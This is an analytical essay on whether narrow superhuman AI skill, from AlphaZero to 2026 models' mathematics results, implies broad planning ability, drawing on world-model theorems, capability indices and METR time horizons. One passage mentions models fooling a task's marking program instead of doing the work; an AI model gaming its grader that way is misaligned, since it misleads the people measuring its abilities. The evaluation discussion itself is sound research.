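AlphaZero trained for chess for nine hours, over 44 million games, using about 5,000 specialised processors. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

### What the game supplied for free

Silver and colleagues list what they gave AlphaZero. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score the result. It could also start a new game at any time, and it had only a limited set of moves to consider. An agent planning in the real world has far fewer of these advantages, though agents built on language models have substitutes for some of them.

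| Supplied by the game | The doctor's clinic | Substitutes in language-model agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Regulations exist, but officials interpret them, and no rulebook covers residents or rivals | Partial: broad knowledge from text, which may be wrong about this town |
| A perfect simulator | She cannot run the town forward to see who comes | Good for software, which an agent can simply run; weak for people and markets |
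| The chance to reset | She cannot unsign a lease or easily win back lost trust | Good for digital work, where an agent can restore a copy; none for a real negotiation |
| A clear win | Patient numbers come late, and people disagree about what the clinic is for | Good for formal proofs and code with thorough tests; elsewhere, mostly the opinion of a person or another model |
| Few legal moves | She can do almost anything, at any time | Fairly good: the model suggests a few plausible actions |

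Where there is no short list of moves, a language model can supply one, playing much the same role as P(a) in the selection rule. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program deletes the illegal ones. A language model can narrow down a far larger set of options, such as everything the doctor might say to her bank. But it may leave out the best option, and the doctor would have no way of noticing.

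Replacing the simulator with a learned model is harder. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that was not given the rules and learned to predict the effects of its moves. It matched the superhuman performance of earlier planning programs in board games and set new records on Atari. In Go, its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, its play stopped improving at about 100 simulations per search and got slightly worse with much longer searches, probably because the learned model was less accurate for Atari, according to the paper.

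Long plans are especially vulnerable to such errors. If a planner predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all 100 steps of a plan correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). It can recover by checking the actual result and planning again, as a chess program does after every move. The doctor can too, but some of her results take a year to arrive. Although MuZero was not given the rules, it still received scores and could start over millions of times.

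Software and formal mathematics offer the best substitutes for a game's simulator, reset and clear win, which helps to explain why AI progressed so rapidly there. Success in those fields is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can plan without these features.

### Whether a narrow success is a first step

Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The network that had mastered chess could not play Go. Only the method carried over, not the skill, and people arguing about narrow success often fail to distinguish the two.

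In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which were each described as a step towards something much more general. The objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Calling something a first step assumes that the remaining steps exist and lead to the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle between narrow and general intelligence was common sense.

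Mitchell also warns about "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for naming parts of a program after the human abilities that programmers hope to reproduce. McDermott suggested that a programmer who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood. "Planning" could be one of these names. AlphaZero searches through individual moves, whereas a doctor thinks in large, vague units such as "win over the local doctors" and fills in the details later. Calling both "planning" doesn't show that skill at one brings skill at the other.

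François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the more radical objection that all intelligence is specialised, so "general" intelligence doesn't exist. An octopus's brain is specialised for living as an octopus, for example, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. If he is right, a superhuman chess program and a human strategist are specialists in different things, and no amount of progress in one field produces general superiority.

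Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017); MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including worlds in which the past has no bearing on the future. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for exactly one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads as

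(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. On the 73% coin, it does nearly as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. In a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads, while a person would soon predict each flip almost perfectly. These predictors differ in generality even though none of them can beat chance on a truly random coin.

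This is a convincing answer to the argument from the theorem. Yudkowsky then made a bolder comparison with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which learned Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people knew about the game. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not similarly surpass human understanding of reasoning and science, though he allowed that someone might counter the comparison. But AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, unlimited new games and an undisputed winner in each. Yudkowsky's general reply, that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it, is true, but he didn't show how a system would get quick, reliable feedback on a ten-year plan.

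Yudkowsky also used chess to question whether large groups of people are much better planners than individuals. Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains often combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. If so, a system might not need to be thousands of times better than one person to out-plan an organisation. However, the game is poor evidence about tasks that divide well, because a chess game is hard to divide among thousands of players, while a hospital chain can give its legal work to lawyers and its hiring to managers.

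On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. They point out that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, while a variant of the method behind AlphaGo set new records in chess and also learned Atari games. They advise judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. This advice is helpful as long as the reader asks whether one trained system learned the new task or its developers trained another system for it. Judged as a single trained system, AlphaZero was still narrow, but its training method was fairly general.

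GPT-3 does much better on this test, and Mitchell was probably wrong to group it with Deep Blue. Through few-shot learning, it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. By 2026, a single successor or rival model could be used for conversation, translation, software and mathematical research, so it makes sense to call GPT-3 a step towards more general systems. Deep Blue fits the fallacy far better. It was barely a step even towards the next breakthrough in chess, AlphaZero, which used none of the specialised techniques of conventional chess engines.

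Mitchell had a stronger point when she observed that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines. If that was true of chess and Go, it might also have been true of mathematics. The Riemann proof greatly weakened the objection that those games are finite, whereas a mathematician has no fixed board and no short list of moves. It suggests that a reliable check on success matters more than a small number of options. Doubts that AI will learn to plan in the world should therefore rest less on the number of possible actions and more on how hard it is to tell good plans from bad ones.

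Later events have also supported only part of what Chollet and Yudkowsky wrote. Chollet wrote that the AI systems of his day specialised in extremely narrow tasks such as playing Go, which no longer fairly describes leading models. His emphasis on the surroundings has held up better, because AI's greatest successes still depend on verifiers and test environments that people built. Yudkowsky was right that one system could become much more general than a Go program. But those general models started from an enormous amount of human writing, so they resemble the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, more than AlphaGo Zero. He also gave protein folding as an example of what a superhuman AI might solve. A specialised system succeeded at it, although the problem had seemed to require general intelligence, and by 2021 Mitchell could list it among the successes of deep learning.

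In a more recent post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. If people are already near that limit, there is little room above them, so this view threatens the margin premise more than the breadth premise. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity but thinks the post is mostly wrong. The chess ratings alone show that there can be a great deal of room above the best human at a task.

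*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability, and that failures at seemingly obvious tasks don't by themselves disprove it. If so, neither a list of theorems nor a list of silly mistakes can settle whether superhuman ability at one task carries over to planning in the world. Whether a model's abilities tend to rise together is a separate question that requires data on many models.

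### What a broadly competent planner must know

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate general learning with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can also find her way to places she has never visited. The rules given to AlphaZero served as its map. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent might not need a map, because it could react to the world directly.

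Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a broadly competent agent must have such a map. They use "world model" to mean the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken. Researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

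Their theorem makes four assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of situations, the agent can see its situation completely, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal. It must also be competent at goals with up to *n* steps in sequence, which means that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The number δ is its failure rate. A tester who sets goals and watches what the agent does can then recover each probability P with an error of at most

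√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at 1,001 steps reveals each such probability to within 0.071. Succeeding at very long goals, even fairly rarely, therefore requires accurate knowledge of the environment.

The proof has the agent choose between bets. Suppose a button opens a door on 30% of presses, and the tester wants to discover that number. The tester gives the agent a goal it can achieve by pressing the button 100 times and getting either at most *k* openings or more than *k*. The agent's first action commits it to one of these bets. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 30 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 30. The tester raises *k* one step at a time, finds that the agent switches near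 30, and infers that the chance is about 30%.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show that a competent agent uses its world model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information.

The theorem's main limitation as support for the step is the direction of its inference. It starts with competence at many long goals and concludes that the agent has a world model, whereas the step starts with narrow skill and concludes that the system has broad competence. The proof does help a defender of the step in one way, because it requires success at only a small set of simple goals, and the resulting model would in principle be enough to plan for any goal in the same environment. Training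 on a few tasks could therefore produce knowledge that is useful for many others in that environment, but even a perfect model of the chessboard contains no information about the world outside the game.

By combining their theorem with earlier work, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can plan for new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other, but that adapting to a changed environment can require this knowledge. In a familiar town, it may be enough for the doctor to know that busy clinics tend to have good reputations. In an unfamiliar one, she would need to know whether a good reputation brings patients or a crowded waiting room creates the reputation.

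The theorem's conditions also resemble the advantages of a game. An agent that can always return to any earlier situation can in effect reset, and probabilities that never change amount to fixed rules. The clinic has neither, because a bankruptcy may be final and a rival can change its behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and shows that competence at a much smaller range of goals is enough. The environment must still be finite and unchanging, and every situation must be reachable from every other.

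Richens and colleagues conclude that if broad competence requires an accurate world model, producing that competence is at least as hard as learning the model. This is a reason to doubt that there is a quick route from games to the world. Where nobody can learn the dynamics well enough, an agent has no guarantee of success at long-horizon goals and must learn as it acts, only as fast as the world responds.

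*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real agents know some parts of their world well and others badly, and that a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. It proves that, for any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and current situation, some sufficiently long goal pushes its success rate below any chosen fraction of the best possible. This doesn't rule out broad planning superiority, since a system could out-plan every government without being competent at everything. Yudkowsky asks why arguments against such superiority don't also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees, and his question applies here because people fail at some long goals too.

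Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A transition is the move from one situation to another after a given action. When the agent passes on a transition, its implied probabilities there must be close to the true ones. For goals of 100 steps, they report a maximum error of 0.67%, compared with the 5.31% allowed by the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at transitions the agent had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door along a nearly optimal route, but when its goal was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

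The maze shows why an average score can mislead in either direction. Many plans depend on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form for an online order. An agent that understands the bottlenecks can succeed while knowing almost nothing else, and one that misunderstands them can fail despite knowing almost everything else. The licence is a bottleneck for the clinic, and a safety argument about a larger plan should also identify the steps the plan depends on and give evidence about them. Lu and colleagues' procedure cannot supply that evidence by itself, because the tester needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, before certifying the transition. The tester can look up that probability in a maze, but nobody knows before the clinic opens how many patients will stay if the rival practice cuts its prices.

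## Checking whether AI abilities rise together

Unlike a chess engine, a leading language model of 2026 can prove theorems, write software and draft a business plan. If such abilities tend to rise together, a record score in mathematics is some evidence of better planning. Researchers can check whether these abilities rise together, mostly by using benchmark scores, and the answer bears directly on the breadth premise.

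### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets one capability score, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected result on a benchmark is

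expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same kind of curve as the chess formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model should score 50% when C equals D, and the slope determines how fast that changes as capability rises. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, can behave quite differently:

| | WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI, abstract puzzles (slope 0.21) |
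|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the scores, and gives a range of plausible values for each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

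A good fit means that one number per model predicts much of how the models perform across these benchmarks. This is limited evidence of breadth, because the data include a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Deep Blue would have no such scores, so the data leave out superhuman specialists like it. The index therefore describes how abilities go together in models that developers built to be broad.

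The benchmarks are also a selection, since each must produce a score between 0 and 1, and nobody has such a test for running a clinic for five years. The scale also lacks a human reference point. Most people can solve ARC-AGI's puzzles but would do little better than guess on GPQA, the doctoral-level science test, and for years many models showed the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both patterns, so a model's ECI cannot show whether it is better or worse at planning than the best human.

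### What a general factor would show

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a general factor and report the share of the variance in scores that it explains. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share for the leading component is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, a single component explains 73% of the variance in their scores. Epoch AI found that benchmarks rank AI models in largely the same order, which is why it uses a single scale for its index. The index correlates strongly with nearly all the benchmarks, but this is expected because it is calculated from them.

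A large general factor can come from little more than the calendar. Take two imaginary tests on which newer models do better. Across all models, release date alone spreads the scores on each test with a standard deviation of 12 points. Models of the same date differ by another 4 points, and among them a good result on one test has no connection with a good result on the other. The correlation across the whole collection is nevertheless

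12² / (12² + 4²) = 144/160 = 0.9

With ten such tests, the leading component would explain 91% of the variance, even though a model that beat its contemporaries on one test would be no more likely to beat them on the other nine. Epoch AI warns about this effect. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain high correlations even for benchmarks on which current models differ, such as FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and METR's time horizons.

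A high share of variance is therefore decent evidence that next year's models will beat this year's at most things, probably including planning. It is much weaker evidence that a model with an unusual lead in mathematics has an unusual lead in planning. Testing whether those leads go together requires comparing models from about the same date, field by field.

### The leader in mathematics trailed in software

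Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to make this comparison by re-estimating a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit. A mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 170. When Epoch refits the index, scores can change even for models with no new results, so only scores from the same release are comparable.

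Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

Astra's two scores are six points apart. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, six points can be the difference between 50% and 78%, and on one like WeirdML, between 50% and 62%. The gap is noticeable but much smaller than the progress of the preceding year or so. Even in software, its weaker field, Astra scored 14 points above GPT-5's general score of 150. Scores in both fields had risen a long way together, but the best model in one field was not the best in the other.

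These profiles seem to persist within a company's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Claude models had done better in software than their general scores implied. Their shortfall in mathematics may have been closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

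The details depend on which tests are used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that in one comparison Astra matched the score of Fable 5.1 working through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also found that an upgrade can improve one skill while making a related one worse. In a test of long office assignments, Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

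This record gives the breadth premise some support, but it is incomplete. One model was at or near the top in mathematics, puzzles, law and biology at once, which no AI could manage in Deep Blue's day. However, the index only ranks models against one another, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two top-ranked models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. Kan and colleagues also deliberately left out industries where they expect AI to matter less, such as government and real estate, yet an argument about AI that out-plans governments needs evidence from such fields.

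### Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

Narrow superhuman performance is clearest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. This count has the advantage of using a fixed list. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that progress is hard to judge from volume. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas within a year, but the value of the additional papers was hard to judge.

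The count doesn't show what kind of mathematics the models do well. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers took up this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), written in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He doubted that language models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because models that good would, at their speed, have produced a flood of results. He also noticed that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved were settled by counterexamples, and he asked whether the models had a special talent for finding them.

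The idea of a counterexample is hard to pin down. A counterexample is normally an object that breaks a general rule, such as a single black swan. Gowers contrasts this with Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Proving the theorem means finding a number N beyond which the rule always holds, so N is logically a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists. But nobody would say that Vinogradov found a counterexample, because the difficult part was proving something about all the numbers above N.

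*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 OpenAI papers from October on 372 open problems. They fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The models are evidently good at general proofs too, so the theory that they have a special talent for counterexamples looks wrong.

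The failures are just as relevant to planning. The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, or about 9%, and fully solved about 6%. That is still a superhuman record, since no human had solved any of them. But a low success rate is acceptable in mathematics because each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, and because someone can separate good proofs from bad ones. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A doctor planning a clinic cannot make thousands of attempts and keep only the successes.

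Proofs also don't change the world straight away. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas and found uses for them. That work consists largely of deciding what to aim for, whereas the October problems came with their goals already set.

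### Predicting planning from mathematics

Statistics offers a simple way to turn a correlation into a prediction. Suppose that mathematical and planning ability correlate at 0.5 in some population. (The figure is invented, because planning has no agreed score.) If both abilities follow a bell curve and we measure them in standard deviations from the average, then

expected planning ability = 0.5 × mathematical ability

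With a correlation of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level roughly one person in 32,000 reaches, should be about 2 above average in planning. About one person in 44 plans that well, so the prediction is for a capable planner who is far from the best. Individuals vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, so the chance that this person is also 4 standard deviations above average in planning is only about 1%.

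A defender of the step could reply that the systems of 2026 are much further ahead in mathematics than that. If a system is 10 standard deviations above average in mathematics, its expected planning ability is 5 standard deviations above average, a level that one person in 3.5 million reaches, and its chance of exceeding 4 rises to about 88%. A big enough lead in mathematics seems to make even a moderate correlation sufficient for the step.

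Arithmetic and planning ability probably correlate to some degree among people, and a pocket calculator is hundreds of standard deviations better than the average person at arithmetic. This formula would therefore wrongly predict that the calculator plans better than anyone in history. The two abilities correlate among people because both depend on schooling, health and the same brain, none of which made the calculator good at arithmetic. A correlation in a population supports predictions about new members whose abilities arose in the same way, so this one does not support predictions about a calculator.

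More computing power, more data and better algorithms tend to improve most of a language model's abilities, so a correlation among earlier models is a better guide to a new model than any correlation among people. However, the correlation holds only while developers keep improving models in roughly the same way. If a company devotes a large training run to theorem proving, because the proof checker Lean can mark millions of answers automatically, the model's mathematics can improve greatly while its planning hardly improves. A prediction of its planning ability based on the old correlation would then be much too high. The more a model's mathematical ability exceeds its general level, the more likely it is that something specific to mathematics produced the gap.

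Giving the same model some planning to do is more informative. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and also wrote a marketing plan and set prices. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had done this work.

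Mollick stopped there, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business. Some of the infrastructure assumed in the plan to be easy to create did not exist yet, and he was unsure how Fable would handle sales and marketing. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20–40%. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week might be enough for a real attempt. The trial is good evidence that a 2026 model can draft a plausible plan in an unfamiliar field, but it did not test whether the model could revise that plan over the following months.

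Another trial exposed a weakness in judgment. Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks found no major errors in Fable's research, but its first version was a tedious series of web pages and tests, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without accounting for what Auden had written about them. It identified none of these problems itself, but fixed each within minutes of Mollick's complaint.

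Mollick calls this "Jagged AGI" and says the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. He admits he sometimes couldn't tell whether the model or his instructions were at fault. But if the weakness is real, it matters a lot for long plans. Lean rejects a faulty proof whether or not the model suspects a fault, but when the doctor's patients quietly stop coming, someone has to notice and work out why before anything can improve.

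### Three views of generality

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that we should expect AI abilities to be uneven. Their "strange intelligence" combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike ours, sometimes within a single field. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to weight all those goals into a single score. Equally plausible formulas will therefore give the same system very different scores. They add that even if IQ scores track some wider ability in people, that is a correlation within one species.

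Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 ranks higher depends on whether one looks at mathematics or software, which supports their argument. But the argument does not rule out broad planning superiority. A system that was better than a government at every skill required in a contest between them would score higher however those skills were weighted. The lack of a single scale only means that a high total score doesn't show such all-round superiority.

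In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that we lack adequate methods for measuring. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Changing the test conditions revealed that it was reacting to unconscious cues from its questioners.

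Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong thing to look for. Like Chollet, they argue that humans are specialists, and they add that people mistake their own range for generality. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because people in general are bad at it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

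They propose to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn. Their target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads limited capacity over unrelated tasks should do worse than one that concentrates on a few. General-purpose models are competing on GDPx in fields from law to materials science, which fits this prediction poorly, though the test may lack good specialised systems to compare them with.

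Replacing generality with adaptability does little to make the step less worrying, because a system that could quickly learn to exceed people at anything important could learn to out-plan them, however specialised it was at the start. But the proposal suggests a way to get better evidence than adding up a model's existing skills. A tester could give the model an unfamiliar kind of planning task and measure how much experience it needs to become good at it.

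The most optimistic view is that a system becomes general by mastering more and more tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as developers improved and combined their methods, and language models have largely proved him right. However, a model that does well on a thousand kinds of task it was trained on might have a thousand separate skills. In that case, its results on those tasks could not show how well it would do on a new kind.

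New tasks can show whether a model has more than a memorised procedure. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. It clearly wasn't just following a memorised procedure. But although the details were new, the task was still programming, where Fable had enormous experience to draw on.

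### Transfer from mathematics and code

Transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another, is how learning to prove theorems would make a model better at planning. Companies can train models on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, because the results can be checked automatically. If this training also makes models better at hiring or negotiation, then progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to open-ended ones, even if feedback on the open-ended tasks remains slow.

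A researcher can measure the transfer rate by training one of two copies of a model on mathematics alone, then comparing both on work the training didn't cover. If the training raises mathematics by 10 points on some common scale and negotiation by 2, the transfer rate is 0.2. At that rate, raising negotiation by 10 points would require raising mathematics by 50. The rate might fall as training continues, if the early gains come from widely useful habits such as checking one's work and the later ones from tricks useful only in mathematics.

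Comparing commercial models is a poor substitute for this experiment, because too much changes between releases. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so its improvement outside mathematics could have come from any of them. Claude's mathematical ability caught up with its general level, perhaps because Anthropic trained it harder on mathematics, or perhaps because its other skills helped.

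The scores count against the possibility that mathematical skill transfers completely to other tasks. Software should be among the easiest places for it to transfer, since both fields reward exact reasoning and have reliable checks. If transfer were complete, Astra, which holds the record in mathematics, should also have led in software, unless Fable 5.1 had some separate advantage there. Lee's figures show Astra three points behind. Anthropic may well have trained Fable 5.1 more heavily on software, but then that direct training helped more than whatever Astra gained from its mathematics. There is less reason to expect strong transfer to hiring, where both the skills and the feedback are less like those in mathematics.

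Developers can also train models on business tasks directly and depend less on transfer. On Artificial Analysis's version of a business workflow test, Astra scored 69%, against 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Workflows suit direct training because someone can specify the correct outcome in advance. To train a model on decisions such as which services a town needs, a developer would first have to find a trustworthy way to grade the answers.

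## Measuring planning as tasks get longer

Mollick ended his trial before Fable had to run the newsletter, so the trial did not test the length premise. Most people who argue for that premise point to one measurement, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the AI succeeds, it usually works several times faster than the person would.

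### From human hours to a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of 228 tasks have lengths estimated this way.

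The tasks range from about a second to about 30 hours. They are well specified, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

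The model then attempts every task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it fooled the marking program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, in which t is the length of the task and h and β are numbers fitted for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

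This is the curve from the chess ratings again, with the logarithm of task length in place of the opponent's rating. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which roughly reproduces the early 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

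| Length of task for a person | Model's expected success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

This model can handle a day and a half of work at once with a 50% success rate, but only a little over an hour of work with an 80% success rate.

The percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

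### The trend up to November 2026

METR's first plot, in March 2025, showed the leading time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time before revision | Doubling time after |
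|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. People had successfully timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

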